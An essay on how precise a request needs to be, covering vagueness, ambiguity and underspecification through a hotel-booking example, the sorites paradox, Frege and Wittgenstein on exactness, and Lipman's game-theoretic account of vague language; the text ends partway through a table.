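# How precise a goal or request needs to be

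## What it means for a request to be vague, general, ambiguous or incomplete

In the philosophy of language, a word is vague if it has borderline cases, things to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Standard examples are "tall", "bald" and "heap". Philosophers have argued about such words since the fourth century BC, mostly because the words lead to a paradox. People often use vague words to instruct each other, and the instructions mostly work, which raises the question of how exact an instruction has to be. Lawyers, psychologists and economists have all had to deal with this question, as have engineers who build AI agents, programs that carry out a person's instructions.

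A request can lack detail in different ways, and these have different remedies. The everyday word "vague" covers almost all of them, which makes it too loose for practical purposes. The differences show in this message from a traveller to a friend who has offered to make the arrangements: "Book me a cheap hotel near the station before Friday."

### The hotel request, word by word

"Cheap" and "near" are vague. If rooms in the town cost between €40 and €400 a night, the €40 room is cheap and the €400 room is not, but a €95 room could be counted either way. In a 1902 dictionary, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave the definition that most later work starts from, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reprints. He called a proposition vague when there are possible cases about which it is intrinsically uncertain whether the speaker, had she thought of them,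 would have counted them in or out. By "intrinsically" he meant that the uncertainty arises because the speaker's own habits of using the word don't settle these cases, not because the listener is ignorant.

To the friend, not knowing a sharp limit looks similar to vagueness. Suppose the traveller's employer pays up to a fixed sum per night and the friend does not know the sum. The friend can find out the exact limit with a phone call. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, contrasts "tall" with a basketball team's definite minimum height, about 183 or 184 cm, which the people sorting the players do not know. "Tall" seems to have no such figure. Specifying the context, as in "cheap for central Zurich in August", moves the borderline cases up the price scale but does not remove them.

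A word is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings, as "bank" does. If the town has two railway stations, most people would also call a request that mentions "the station" ambiguous, but linguists use the term more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the parallel case of "Jane's sister will come to visit" when Jane has several sisters. The word "sister" has the same meaning whichever sister is coming. The distinction matters little to the friend, because in both cases there are a few separate candidates, and the traveller had one in mind and can say which. "Before Friday" is ambiguous even in the strict sense. It can apply to the booking (make the reservation by Thursday) or to the stay (a room for some night earlier in the week), much as "between the rocks" in "John floated the boat between the rocks" can describe where the floating happened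 or where the boat ended up.

A single word can be both vague and ambiguous. "Cheap" can mean low in price or shoddy, and even once it is clear that the traveller meant low in price, some prices will still be borderline. Similarly, in an example from LibreTexts' *Being Too Vague*, changing "a poor person" to "a financially poor person" removes the ambiguity but not the vagueness.

"A hotel" is general because it covers many buildings, nearly all of them clearly. "Prime number" is general but not vague at all. Requests are often general on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a girl who asks for a toy rather than clothes. She narrows the range of presents, avoids having to choose one, and keeps the surprise. The traveller who asks for "a hotel" likewise lets someone else make a choice she does not want to make.

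Sometimes, though, she would care. Suppose the traveller uses a wheelchair and forgot to mention it. "A hotel" covers buildings with steps at the door, and she needs one without. The request is then underspecified, which means that its words and context together do not determine which of several actions she wants. Context often fills such a gap. "Filet mignon" does not specify raw or cooked, but a diner expects it cooked and a butcher's customer expects it raw. If the friend has known the traveller for years, her wheelchair is part of the context and nothing is missing. A stranger at a booking desk lacks that context. He can tell from the word "cheap" that he may have to ask about price, but nothing in the request would prompt him to ask about steps.

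The last gap is in the traveller's preferences, so rewording her request would not remove it. Suppose one room costs €60 and is twenty-five minutes' walk from the station, and another costs €110 and is across the road from it. Her preferences are complete if, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. But she may never have weighed money against walking, and have no ranking of the two rooms at all. Her preferences are then incomplete, which some decision theorists consider perfectly reasonable. Asking her may not produce an answer, because she may not have one yet.

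### Precise, accurate, informative

A statement or request is precise when it has a sharp boundary, so that it either covers a given case or does not. Precision does not guarantee two other virtues that people tend to associate with it.

Precision is different from accuracy, or agreement with the facts. "The hotel is 412 metres from the station" is precise but false if the hotel is 900 metres away, when the vague "the hotel is a short walk away" might have been true. Precision is also different from the amount of information in a statement, meaning roughly how much it rules out. "The room costs less than €10,000 a night" sets an exact limit but is useless because it rules out so little. "The room is cheap" sets no exact limit but rules out much more.

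According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more specific a claim is, the less likely it is to be true. Someone unsure where to find the weather channel is more likely to be right if she says "forty-something" than if she guesses 43. Her answer is less detailed but still has a sharp boundary, since every channel number is either in the forties or not.

Some familiar arguments about vague language look weaker once these properties are distinguished. The convenience of broad categories explains why a language would have general words, but not why the edges of those words are blurred. Yet commentators often use it to explain vagueness, noting that I can call your sweater red without checking whether it is scarlet. People can make a similar mistake when they overestimate the value of precision. "Under €80" helps the friend more than "cheap" does, but partly because it gives him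 new information about the traveller's budget.

These terms are less clear-cut than the definitions suggest. Scheffler, in *Vagueness*, complains that there is little or no agreement even on what the opposite of vagueness is. "Borderline" seems to have borderline cases of its own. Twilight is the borderline between day and night, for example, but it is hard to say exactly when it begins. If "vague" is itself vague, then so is "precise". Some philosophers deny that there is a real regress of borderline cases. The dispute matters little for requests, because the useful comparison is between a more exact wording and a less exact one.

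### The sorites paradox

The paradox that made vagueness famous takes its name from *soros*, Greek for heap, and tradition credits it to Eubulides of the Megarian school. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and one more grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains are not a heap. Mahtani runs the argument on the heights of male undergraduates, from 200 cm down to 100 cm in a thousand steps of a millimetre. It runs equally well on the price of a room:

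1. A room at €40 a night is cheap.
2. If a room at some price is cheap, then a room costing one cent more is also cheap.
3. From 1 and 2, a room at €40.01 is cheap.
4. From 3 and 2, a room at €40.02 is cheap.
5. After 96,000 steps of this kind, a room at €1,000 a night is cheap.

Line 1 is plainly true, line 5 is plainly false, and each step between them is elementary logic. Line 2, which philosophers call the tolerance principle, therefore looks like the mistake. But in ordinary logic, denying it means accepting that at some price a room is cheap while a room one cent dearer is not, and nobody seems ever to have identified such a cutoff. The argument also works in reverse. If a €1,000 room is not cheap, and taking off one cent never makes a room cheap, then no room is cheap at any price.

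The sorites paradox also arises in practical decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington on the unwelcome task that one could always just as well do tomorrow. Similarly, a friend who raises his price limit one euro at a time, asking at each step whether one more euro could matter, may book something very expensive without being able to say which step was the mistake.

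There are three leading accounts of what has gone wrong in the argument:

- On the epistemic view, "cheap" does have an exact cut-off price, which nobody can know, and line 2 is simply false.
- Supervaluationists hold that there are many admissible places to draw the line and that a sentence is true only if it comes out true on all of them, so that line 2 is false wherever the line goes although no one price is the cut-off.
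- Degree theorists hold that "this room is cheap" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1, and that each step up in price loses a little truth until none remains.

All three views have drawbacks, as Mahtani says of every response so far. Defenders of the epistemic view have to explain how careless everyday usage could have fixed a boundary to the cent. The other two views replace that one boundary with two, such as the one between what is completely true and what is slightly less than completely true, and these seem no less artificial.

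The philosopher John MacFarlane argues in *Vagueness as Indecision* that vagueness is literal indecision about where to draw a line. On his account, calling an apple large means adopting a plan for using the word and inviting others to share it. Someone can plan to count apples of 84 mm and over as large without having decided about one of 78 mm, just as they can plan to buy toothpaste without having chosen a brand. Line 2 sounds true because people sense that proposing a sharp cut-off at any particular place would usually be a bad idea, which gives tolerance a practical explanation.

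This puts MacFarlane at odds with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. According to its entry, nobody can make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it, and a speaker who uses it that way is taking a special liberty. MacFarlane replies with the example of a supervisor in an apple-sorting plant who declares an 84 mm apple large and an 83 mm apple medium. Her workers would know how to proceed, and it would be very odd of them to add that the smaller apple "isn't really medium". I find this reply convincing for workplaces but less so for words like "child", where many other people have a stake in the usage. The friend booking a hotel doesn't need to settle the dispute, because "by cheap I mean under €80" gives him a figure whether it reports a meaning or creates one. Without that figure, none of the accounts would help him, since even on the epistemic view there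 is a cut-off but he cannot find out where it is.

### Two separate questions about precision

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, who helped create modern logic, thought an ideal language would be precise and saw the vagueness of ordinary speech as a defect to remove. Many people outside philosophy feel, less strongly, that a more exact request is better, other things being equal. This raises the question of whether precision has any value apart from its useful effects.

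Suppose Ana asks a friend for "a cheap hotel near the station", and Ben asks another friend for "a hotel under €80 a night within 600 metres of Central Station". Both get the same room at the same price, the friends spend equal time searching, and neither traveller worries during the search or quarrels afterwards. If Ben's request is still better, precision has value in itself, apart from its useful effects. If not, its value is only instrumental. The test works only if every useful effect is the same in both cases, including reassurance and Ben's ability to complain if the room costs €95. The friends must also start out equally well informed about what each traveller wants, or the test will measure the value of information instead. The same test applies to vagueness. The surprise the girl got by asking for "a toy" is also an effect, so it doesn't show that vagueness has value in itself,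 and it came from generality anyway.

The other question is when a request contains enough to act on. Even if Ben's wording matters only for its effects, travellers may still need to be exact, just as a passenger needs a train ticket that has no value in itself. The value of exact wording would then depend on what it changes, which differs from one request to the next.

Whether a vague request is precise enough can depend on the surroundings, as MacFarlane's apple example shows. Eleven apples lie on a table, and someone says "give me the four large ones". The listener hands over the biggest four. They don't need to settle how wide an apple must be to count as large, because every cut-off that leaves exactly four large apples picks out the same ones. If someone adds a twelfth apple almost the size of the fourth largest, the same words may no longer be enough. The same is true of the hotel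 request. In a town with one hotel at €55 and another at €240, "cheap" identifies the hotel as well as a price would. If ten hotels charge between €70 and €110, the friend will have to guess or ask.

A precise request can also be incomplete. Ben's request sets exact limits on price and distance, but if Ben is the one who uses a wheelchair, it leaves out step-free access, which matters most. "Somewhere cheap, no steps" would have served him better, even though it is less precise.

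Whether to draw a sharp line is then a practical matter, and MacFarlane lists relevant considerations. A sharp line makes sense in the sorting plant if every apple must go in one crate or another, the useful criterion is clear from the start, and the workers can apply it. It makes less sense in a college admissions office that wants between 90 and 100 students and has not yet read the files, because a cutoff score chosen in advance could let in too many or fall in the middle of a cluster of nearly identical applicants. The limits of perception also matter. A line between orange and red is a poor idea for people sorting by eye, but may be reasonable if the paint cans are numbered.

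## Wittgenstein's "Stand roughly here" and the worth of exactness

Frege held that a definition must determine, for every object, whether it falls under the concept. He compared a concept to an area, which must have a sharp boundary. By that standard "cheap" stands for no concept, because nobody has settled whether the €95 room is cheap. The best-known reply is in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which gives examples of orders that people carry out perfectly well although nobody has drawn a sharp boundary.

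### What Frege wanted sharp boundaries for

Frege explained his demand for exactness in an 1896 letter to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which MacFarlane (2020) quotes at length in *Indeterminacy as Indecision*. His concern was proof, and he argued that logic cannot state exact laws with inexact materials, just as geometry could not if it accepted threads as lines and knots as points. An inference also uses the same expression twice, and it goes wrong if the meaning shifts in between. Frege blamed the sorites paradox on treating "heap" as if it had a boundary.

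Frege was less strict about everyday language. He told Peano that everyday languages are not made for conducting proofs, and that they do their job if speaker and listener attach approximately the same thought to a sentence. He would not have objected to the friend who went off to book a cheap hotel. This weakens Wittgenstein's reply a little, since an everyday order that works is no evidence against a rule for proofs.

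The rule causes serious problems even within logic, though. MacFarlane points out that, on Frege's view, logic does not apply even to the inference from "Telly Savalas was a bald actor" to "he was bald". Economics and biology are full of words that fall short of Frege's standard, yet logic is plainly useful there.

Frege also offered little explanation of how listeners understand inexact talk. MacFarlane tries to explain it with the example of a chemist whose assistant is looking at a row of test tubes, from 10 to 25 cm high. If she tells him that the tall one contains hydrofluoric acid, he knows that she means the tallest, and the cut-off for "tall" doesn't matter. If she tells him instead that some of the tall ones contain it, he still understands her, but there is no exact thought for him to recover, because what she has ruled out depends on a cut-off that neither of them has fixed.

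### An order without a boundary

Wittgenstein imagines standing with someone in a city square, pointing, and telling him "Stand roughly there." The speaker draws no boundary, even in thought. The listener walks to about the right place, which is all the speaker wanted. Frege's comparison of a concept to an area presumably meant that people can do nothing with an area whose edges are vague, but the speaker and listener in this example use one successfully.

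A defender of Frege could say that the order "Stand roughly here" works only because an exact order underlies it. Wittgenstein answers that people measured in paces before anybody defined a pace as 75 cm. If someone objects that the pace wasn't an exact measure then, he is happy to call it inexact, but he adds that the objector still owes him a definition of exactness.

An exact definition of "roughly here" is hard to supply. Suppose the speaker draws a chalk line around the spot. The line has breadth, so the edge between two colours would be more exact. Then somebody has to define what counts as overstepping the edge and which instruments to check it with. Each refinement calls for another, and none of them helps the listener stand in a better place. Wittgenstein compares this kind of exactness to an engine that is idling. Similarly, he says that an explanation has to prevent a misunderstanding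 that would otherwise occur, but not every misunderstanding that someone can imagine.

Wittgenstein agrees that "inexact" is a reproach and "exact" is praise. But calling something inexact means that it reaches its goal less perfectly than something more exact would, so the reproach makes sense only once the goal is clear. Nobody is inexact for not giving the distance to the sun to the nearest foot, or for not telling a joiner the width of a table to the nearest thousandth of an inch. A host who tells a late guest that dinner begins at one o'clock exactly is asking for real exactness, though an observatory would measure the time quite differently. Likewise, "Stand roughly here" is exact enough for a man posing for a photograph, but not for an actor who has to stand on a trapdoor and needs a chalk mark.

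This argument has two limits. First, orders that work without a boundary show that a boundary isn't necessary, but one might still be valuable in some other way. Second, as Wittgenstein admits, the point of an order is not always clear, and when it isn't, there may be no answer to whether the order was exact enough.

### Teaching the children a game

In a note beside these remarks, someone tells Wittgenstein to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person protests that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order, and plainly expects the answer no. The protest is fair even though the speaker never thought about dice.

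A sharper definition of "game" would not have fixed the order, because gambling with dice is clearly a game. The order was general, probably on purpose, since the speaker wanted to leave the choice to someone else, and it happened to cover something he did not want. He could have excluded dice in advance, but then he should also have excluded games with matches, games on the roof, and so on without end. He relied on the listener to know what adults generally want for children. If the listener had grown up where every child played dice for pennies, he would have been relying on too much, and a few extra words ("nothing with money") would have fixed the order by adding information.

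He can truthfully say he "didn't mean" dice, even though he never considered them, because he would have said no at once if anyone had asked him beforehand. That was already true of him when he gave the order. If he would have hesitated over a card game played for sweets, that game is a borderline case of what he wanted, and a ruling he makes afterwards is a new decision. Wittgenstein likewise says he could not accept a sharp boundary drawn now around "game" as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he had not wanted to draw one.

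### Exactness that nobody can have

Wittgenstein measures exactness by the goal. Aristotle had already recognised that precision is limited by a person's purpose, and also by the subject. Early in the *Nicomachean Ethics* he advises the reader to look for as much precision as the subject allows, since it is as foolish to demand proofs from an orator as to accept merely plausible arguments from a mathematician. A few chapters later he observes that a carpenter and a geometer both look for the right angle, but the carpenter only as far as it is useful for his work. Wittgenstein also discusses the limit set by the subject. Someone can copy a blurred picture with sharp outlines if the blur is slight. If the colours merge completely, a circle would be as good a copy as a heart, and Wittgenstein thinks that people who look for definitions in ethics or aesthetics are in that position.

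According to Schaff's *On Precision of Expression*, Russell held in his 1923 essay "Vagueness" that only representations, such as words, can be vague or precise, not the things they represent. He argued that all words are vague to some degree, including "or" and "not", because logicians define these through the truth and falsity of sentences, which are already vague. In his view, traditional logic, with its precise symbols, therefore applies only to an "imagined celestial existence". Russell still called precision an ideal that people can approach indefinitely but never reach.

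Schaff gives the example of rivers, which shade into streams. A geographer may stipulate that anything over five metres wide is a river, but then doubtful cases arise in measuring the five metres. Schaff grants that such a convention can matter a great deal in practice. He also thinks Russell went too far in calling every word vague, since a word can be vague in one respect and sharp in another.

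Popper also gave up the ideal of exactness in his intellectual autobiography, *Unended Quest*. He quotes Frege's demand for a sharp boundary and answers that a sharp definition needs sharp defining terms, which themselves need sharp definitions, until the definer reaches undefined terms. Those get their meaning from tradition, which is never very precise, or from their place in a theory, and most theories allow more than one interpretation. "The price of this kettle" has no sharp boundary in Frege's sense but is usually precise enough for the purpose. Popper considers precision a false ideal, like certainty, and thinks that pursuing it for its own sake usually reduces clarity and wastes time. He argues that nobody who tried to sharpen the concept of simultaneity before Einstein found his problem about moving bodies would have hit on Einstein's analysis. He advises rephrasing when a misunderstanding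 has arisen or is foreseeable, and never being more precise than the problem demands. This is very close to Wittgenstein's view of explanations, although Popper had little patience with philosophers who worked on the meanings of words.

### The best case for exactness

Exactness still has value, and Popper himself gave one of the strongest arguments for it. The other arguments are of different kinds, and we can sort them using the test with Ana and Ben, which holds every useful effect fixed.

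Popper argues that a more exact claim rules out more. He defines a theory's informative content as the set of statements incompatible with it, so a theory that prohibits more has more content. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* he compares the claim that the planets move in circles with the claim that they move in ellipses. Since a circle is a special kind of ellipse, the first claim is more precise. It is also easier to refute, because a non-circular elliptical orbit would refute it but not the second claim. In *Unended Quest* he similarly says that the usual purpose of a more precise prediction is to help decide between two theories that differ so little that only finer measurements can separate them.

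Popper calls a claim more precise when it rules out more, which is different from having sharper edges. "Ellipse" has as sharp a boundary as "circle" but covers more shapes. The benefit comes from information, which sharp words often bring with them. If Ana's friend and Ben's friend would rule out the same hotels, this gives no reason to prefer Ben's wording. A defender might reply that knowledge has worth in itself, so a more detailed truth is better even if nobody uses it. That may well be right, but it is a reason to value knowing more, and a sharper word doesn't always tell us more.

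Exactness also makes a speaker easier to hold to account. A hotel that advertises "400 metres to the station" is easier to prove wrong than one that advertises "a short walk to the station". Krifka's *Be Brief and Vague!* mentions the linguist Elinor Ochs Keenan's study of villages in Madagascar, where people preferred less informative statements partly because they are harder to prove wrong. Even if nobody will ever check the hotel's claim, giving a figure still seems to have some value, because the owner is being honest in exposing herself to correction. But honesty sometimes favours vagueness, since an owner who has never measured the distance is more honest if she writes "about 400 metres" than if she writes "412 metres".

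The third argument is that trying to be exact shows people that they don't know what they want. This is much of the appeal of the advice to "be specific", which Eliezer Yudkowsky and the entrepreneur Liron Shapira have both given in posts on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning. Shapira applies it to business ideas. A founder may talk fluently about helping people connect, but get stuck when asked to name one particular person who would use the product and say what that person does now instead. A traveller who has to name the most she would pay may likewise notice that she has never thought about it.

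This benefit often justifies the question, but it disappears under the test, because two people who know their own minds equally well gain nothing from it. The advice isn't quite about sharp boundaries, either. "My neighbour, who loses most of Sunday evening to her invoices" is specific, though "most of" and "evening" are vague. The question can also do harm. A traveller pressed for a limit may say "€80" because it is the first round number that occurs to her, and her friend may then pass over an €82 room across from the station. If she had no limit before he asked, she made one up, and neither of them should treat it as something they discovered about her.

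One argument that exactness has worth in itself is that people admire a watch that keeps time far better than its owner needs. But they don't admire extra digits copied from a calculator, which suggests that they admire the watchmaker's skill. Proofs are a harder case, because an argument whose terms shift in meaning isn't a proof at all. So Frege could say that exactness is part of what he was making, whereas for the traveller it is only a tool. This is the strongest form of the claim, but it gives a reason to want sharp terms only where someone wants a proof.

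The example of the joiner's table counts against all these arguments. If every gain in exactness had some worth in itself, a width given to the thousandth of an inch would be slightly better than one given to the sixteenth, and one given to the millionth slightly better still. Someone could insist that this is so and that the drawbacks always outweigh the gain. The example cannot refute a worth so small that it never affects a decision, but it gives no reason to believe in one.

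Popper made an exception for clarity. He wrote that an increase in clarity has intellectual value in itself, while an increase in precision has value only as a means to some definite end. But clarity should also be judged by what it achieves, since a clearer sentence does not seem better if it helps no reader understand more. His exception makes most sense if understanding is what has the value and "clear" describes sentences that produce it.

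### "7 miles, 11.265 km"

If exactness is worth only what it achieves, it can also do damage. Krifka gives the example of road signs in American national parks, which often showed distances in both miles and kilometres after the Metric Conversion Act of 1975. A driver might read that Eagle Pass was 7 miles, or 11.265 km, away. The conversion is arithmetically correct, but a distance rounded to the nearest mile could be anything from about 10.5 to 12.1 km, and three decimals suggest that somebody measured the road to the metre. Krifka thinks 11 km would have been the better translation, and suspects that such signs helped persuade Americans that the metric system was for rocket scientists.

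Drivers read the figure this way because listeners generally take round numbers as approximate and other numbers as exact. Krifka illustrates this with the road from Amsterdam to Vienna, which he takes to be 965 km long. If someone says that it is 1,000 km, it would be pedantic to answer "No, you're wrong, it's 965." If she says 972 km, the same answer is appropriate, although her figure is much closer to the true length.

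He derives the habit from two preferences, one for short expressions and one for vague interpretations. "One thousand" satisfies both, since it is short and can be interpreted roughly. A listener who hears "nine hundred and sixty-five" might also start by assuming a rough meaning. But a speaker who meant only a rough number could have said "one thousand", so she concludes that he means the longer number exactly. A listener who reasons like this will treat every extra digit as meaningful, even when the speaker didn't intend it to be.

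The same thing happens with requests. If the traveller asks for a room at "about €80", her friend will look at one for €84. If she asks for a room at no more than €83, he will suspect a reason for the odd figure, such as an employer's limit, and reject the €84 room. If she got €83 by converting a round sum from another currency, she has misled him without saying anything false. Krifka's rule is to choose a level of precision adequate for the purpose, which can mean more precision or less. The reply "it's 965" stops being pedantic if it comes from the manager of a transport company who pays drivers by distance.

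### Indecision about where to draw the line

These arguments explain why people can do without sharp lines, but they explain little about what a speaker is doing when she uses a word that has none. MacFarlane thinks that, as with the apples, she is proposing a plan for using the word that is still partly open. He builds on the philosopher Allan Gibbard's view that someone who says "I ought to pack now" is expressing a plan to pack, not describing a fact.

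At any point in their conversation about hotels, the two friends have left open a number of possibilities about the world (what a room costs) and a number of places where they might draw the line for "cheap". MacFarlane treats these as pairs, each combining a complete way the world might be with a complete plan for where to draw every line. When one speaker asserts something and the other accepts it, they discard the pairs that don't fit. If both know that the Astoria charges €70 and the traveller calls it cheap, they discard every plan with a limit below €70, and limits of €75 and €100 both remain open. If neither knows the price, her remark excludes only combinations of price and limit. It rules out a price of €120 with a limit of €100, for example, but not a price of €120 with a limit of €150.

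Later the friend finds a room for €95, and the traveller says that this is cheap too, or that it isn't. Either answer is consistent with what she said before. On MacFarlane's account she has not changed her mind, just as someone who planned to go to Berlin doesn't change her mind by deciding to take the bus. This describes Wittgenstein's card game for sweets well, because the ruling comes afterwards and nobody can say that it was there all along. It doesn't fit the dice, because the speaker had never planned to allow them and would have said so.

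On this account, vagueness can also be useful, because an open plan lets people wait for experience before they commit themselves. MacFarlane notes that legislators and judges sometimes leave a boundary undefined for that reason. The drawback is that two people may settle the open part differently. Game theorists have used formal models to study whether a vague word can ever do better than the best exact one despite this drawback.

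Buchanan (2024), in *Underspecification and Communication*, doubts that indecision about words explains every case in which a loose remark succeeds. A student preparing for a party tells his friend that every beer is in the bucket. He might mean every beer they bought, every beer in the flat, or every beer for the guests, and he need not have had any one of these in mind. His friend understands him anyway, because any of them would do. Buchanan argues that MacFarlane's account handles this example no better than the theories it was meant to replace, and that communication may succeed even when there is no single content the speaker wanted to share.

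The two accounts have much the same practical implications for someone who has to act on a request. The friend who only wants a drink can go to the bucket without asking which beers were meant. Buchanan accepts that not every conversation can continue without such clarification. The chemist's assistant can be careful around the whole row of test tubes without a cut-off for "tall", but if she tells him to lock the tall ones away, he will need one.

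## Describing a stranger at an airport in precise and vague words

If exactness matters only for what it achieves, a vague word might sometimes achieve more than an exact one. The economist Barton Lipman (2025) uses game theory to test this idea in *Why is Language Vague?* The paper, which he first wrote in 1999, has the abstract "I don't know." Lipman asks why people don't agree that "tall" means over 6 foot 2, with other figures for newborns and basketball players.

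### Lipman's theorem

In Lipman's game, a speaker observes something, say a man's height, and sends one message from a fixed list to a listener who doesn't know the height. The listener then chooses an action, and both players receive the same payoff, which depends on the height and the action. Neither therefore has a reason to hide anything. If the list had a message for every height, the speaker would report the height. The interesting and realistic case is when there are fewer messages than heights.

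A speaker can follow a fixed rule, such as saying "tall" for men of 185 cm and above and "short" for everyone else. Her words are then precise, though general, because each stands for a definite set of heights. To model a vague word, Lipman lets the speaker randomise. She might always call a man "tall" if he is 200 cm, never if he is 150 cm, and half the time if he is 178 cm. A listener who hears "tall" then learns that greater heights are more likely, but he can't name the set of heights she means.

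Lipman's Theorem 1 is that if any pair of strategies achieves the best possible average payoff, some pair of fixed rules achieves it too. The proof is short:

1. Let V be the highest average payoff that any speaker and listener can achieve, and suppose that a pair who randomise achieve it.
2. A speaker who randomises is in effect drawing one fixed rule from a collection each time she speaks. Her payoff is therefore a weighted average of what those fixed rules would earn with the same listener.
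3. None of the rules can earn more than V, because V is the highest possible payoff. None that she actually uses can earn less, because that would pull the average below V. So each of them earns exactly V.
4. She can therefore pick any one of these rules, use it every time, and lose nothing.
5. The same reasoning applies to the listener, which leaves a pair of fixed rules that earns V.

Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, since nothing earns more than V. Game theorists call such a pair a Nash equilibrium.

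With shared interests, then, a randomised language can at most tie with the best precise one, and Lipman adds that it usually does worse. A precise language can still be worse than a vague one. For example, "tall" would be useless if it meant "over three metres". The proof also assumes that each player knows the other's strategy, an assumption that several of Lipman's critics reject.

### Three people waiting

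Lipman illustrates the theorem with a speaker who has to describe Mr X to someone picking him up at the airport. The listener can see who is taller than whom, but he can't measure anyone. He may ask one person whether he is Mr X, and the speaker and listener each get 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The speaker has only two words. Suppose two other people are waiting, and each person's height is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1.

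Without a description, the listener finds Mr X a third of the time. The players do best by splitting heights at the median, which here is ½. The speaker says "tall" if Mr X is above it and "short" if he is below it. The listener approaches the tallest person on hearing "tall" and the shortest on hearing "short".

Lipman gives the success rate as 0.583. If Mr X has height h, each of the others is shorter than he is with probability h, so he is the tallest of the three with probability h². When the speaker says "tall", h lies between ½ and 1. The integral of h² over that range is (1 − ⅛)/3 = 7/24, and dividing by the range's width of ½ gives an average of 7/12, or about 0.583. By symmetry, the success rate for "short" is the same. The listener is right to approach the tallest person, since a man above the median is the middle one of the three only 4 times in 12 and the shortest once in 12.

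Now suppose the speaker uses "tall" more as people actually do, with a probability that rises with height. She calls a man at 0.9 "tall" nine times in ten and a man at 0.6 "tall" six times in ten. The listener still does best by approaching the tallest person on hearing "tall" and the shortest on hearing "short", but the two of them now succeed only half the time. The drop comes from men of middling height. A man at 0.6 is the tallest of the three 36% of the time and the shortest only 16% of the time, so the speaker lowers the chance of success whenever she calls him "short".

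Lipman also describes an equilibrium in which the speaker uses one word for middle heights, from about 0.21 to 0.79, and the other for both extremes. The listener who hears the word for the extremes chooses at random between the tallest person and the shortest. Strictly speaking, neither word is vague, since both have sharp boundaries and only the listener randomises.

| How they use the two words | Chance of finding Mr X |
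|---|---|
| No description | 0.33 |
| "Middling" or "extreme", with a random choice between extremes | 0.43 |
| "Tall" with a probability that rises with height | 0.50 |
| "Tall" above the median, "short" below it | 0.58 |

Neither player can improve the "middling or extreme" arrangement alone, but they can improve it together. If the listener always approached the tallest person on hearing "extreme", they would still succeed 43% of the time, as the proof requires. The speaker could then use "extreme" only for men above ⅔, which would raise their success rate to 48%. "Middling" would now cover everyone below ⅔, so the listener would do better to approach the shortest person on hearing it, raising the rate to 56%. Moving the boundary to ½ would then give them the best arrangement.

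The median rule is best however many people are waiting. With ten people, it finds Mr X about 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing at random.

### Objections and replies

Lipman goes through the usual explanations of why people use vague words and argues that the model can include nearly all of them without making vagueness useful.

Lipman answers the common objection that nobody can judge heights well enough to apply a sharp boundary by letting h stand for the speaker's impression of Mr X instead of his true height. The speaker then has to sort impressions into words, and by the theorem a fixed way of sorting them is at least as good as a random one. For example, "tall" might mean that she considers it at least 70% likely that Mr X is above the median height. Lipman agrees that real people don't have such exact probabilities in their heads. But economists' standard ways of relaxing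 this assumption, such as giving a person a set of probabilities, only change what she has to sort.

Others point out that "tall" means different things for a newborn and for a basketball player. A precise language could have a cut-off for each, say 15 inches and 6 foot 10, as long as the speaker and listener both know the context. So many cut-offs might be hard to remember, but Lipman says the question is whether a cut-off is harder to remember than a vague meaning. Existing models of limited memory explain why people would use fewer, more general words, but not why those words would be vague.

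The philosopher Mark Sainsbury suggested that people learn a concept from its central cases outwards. Suppose a newcomer joins a community with an exact cut-off for "tall" and learns it only by hearing people classify each other. She may find out that people below 5 foot 5 are short and people above 6 foot 6 are tall, but have no clear idea about anyone in between. Even a precise word would then become vague as new speakers replaced old ones. Lipman finds this plausible for "red" or "nice", but not for height, because the newcomer could consult a dictionary and a tape measure. He also wonders why the language wouldn't eventually collapse if each generation learned a vaguer version.

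Perhaps, instead, every speaker has a sharp boundary but listeners don't know where it is. Lipman models this by letting the speaker's choice of words depend on something irrelevant that the listener can't see, such as her mood. The speaker and listener would do at least as well if she ignored her mood.

His replies about perception and context follow directly from the theorem, but the last two are weaker. A dictionary helps only if people look up words like "tall", which they hardly ever do, and somebody has to persuade them to follow it. In his reply about mood, he proves that a better convention exists but doesn't explain how millions of speakers who never discuss where they draw their boundaries would arrive at it.

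Lipman blames the model rather than vague words. He finds it far-fetched that every society has tolerated the same inefficiency for thousands of years, and he thinks talking would plainly be harder without vague words. In the models he knows, learning something always means learning that the world lies within a definite set of possibilities. Lipman suspects that people's view of the world is vague to begin with, rather than precise and then vaguely reported, and he knew of no model of that.

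He suggests three possible reasons for using vague words. Vague information may be easier to produce and to take in. Vague terms may also leave room for unforeseen events, as when a contract requires "appropriate care". And people may not know their own preferences exactly, which the statistician Leonard Savage illustrated with the difficulty of composing the best ten-word telegram.

### "Around 40 people came"

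Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, think Lipman was wrong to equate vagueness with randomising. A speaker who calls a square a "rectangle" half the time and a "rhombus" the other half is randomising, but both words have exact definitions, and a square is a clear case of each. On their account, a word is vague if its meaning contains a quantity that stays open even when the context is clear. For example, "around 40" means within t of 40, for some t that nobody has fixed.

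They then describe a case where such a word works better than every precise alternative they allow. A speaker has a rough idea of how many people came to an event. To keep the numbers simple, attendance is always a multiple of ten. She can rule out 0 and 80 and thinks 40 is by far the most likely. The listener starts with no idea and wants to end up with a view as close to hers as possible. She can say either "around 40" or "between x and y" for any two numbers.

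| Attendance | Speaker's probability | Listener's, after "between 10 and 70" | Listener's, after "around 40" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 30 and 50 (each) | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 20 and 60 (each) | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 10 and 70 (each) | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0 and 80 (each) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

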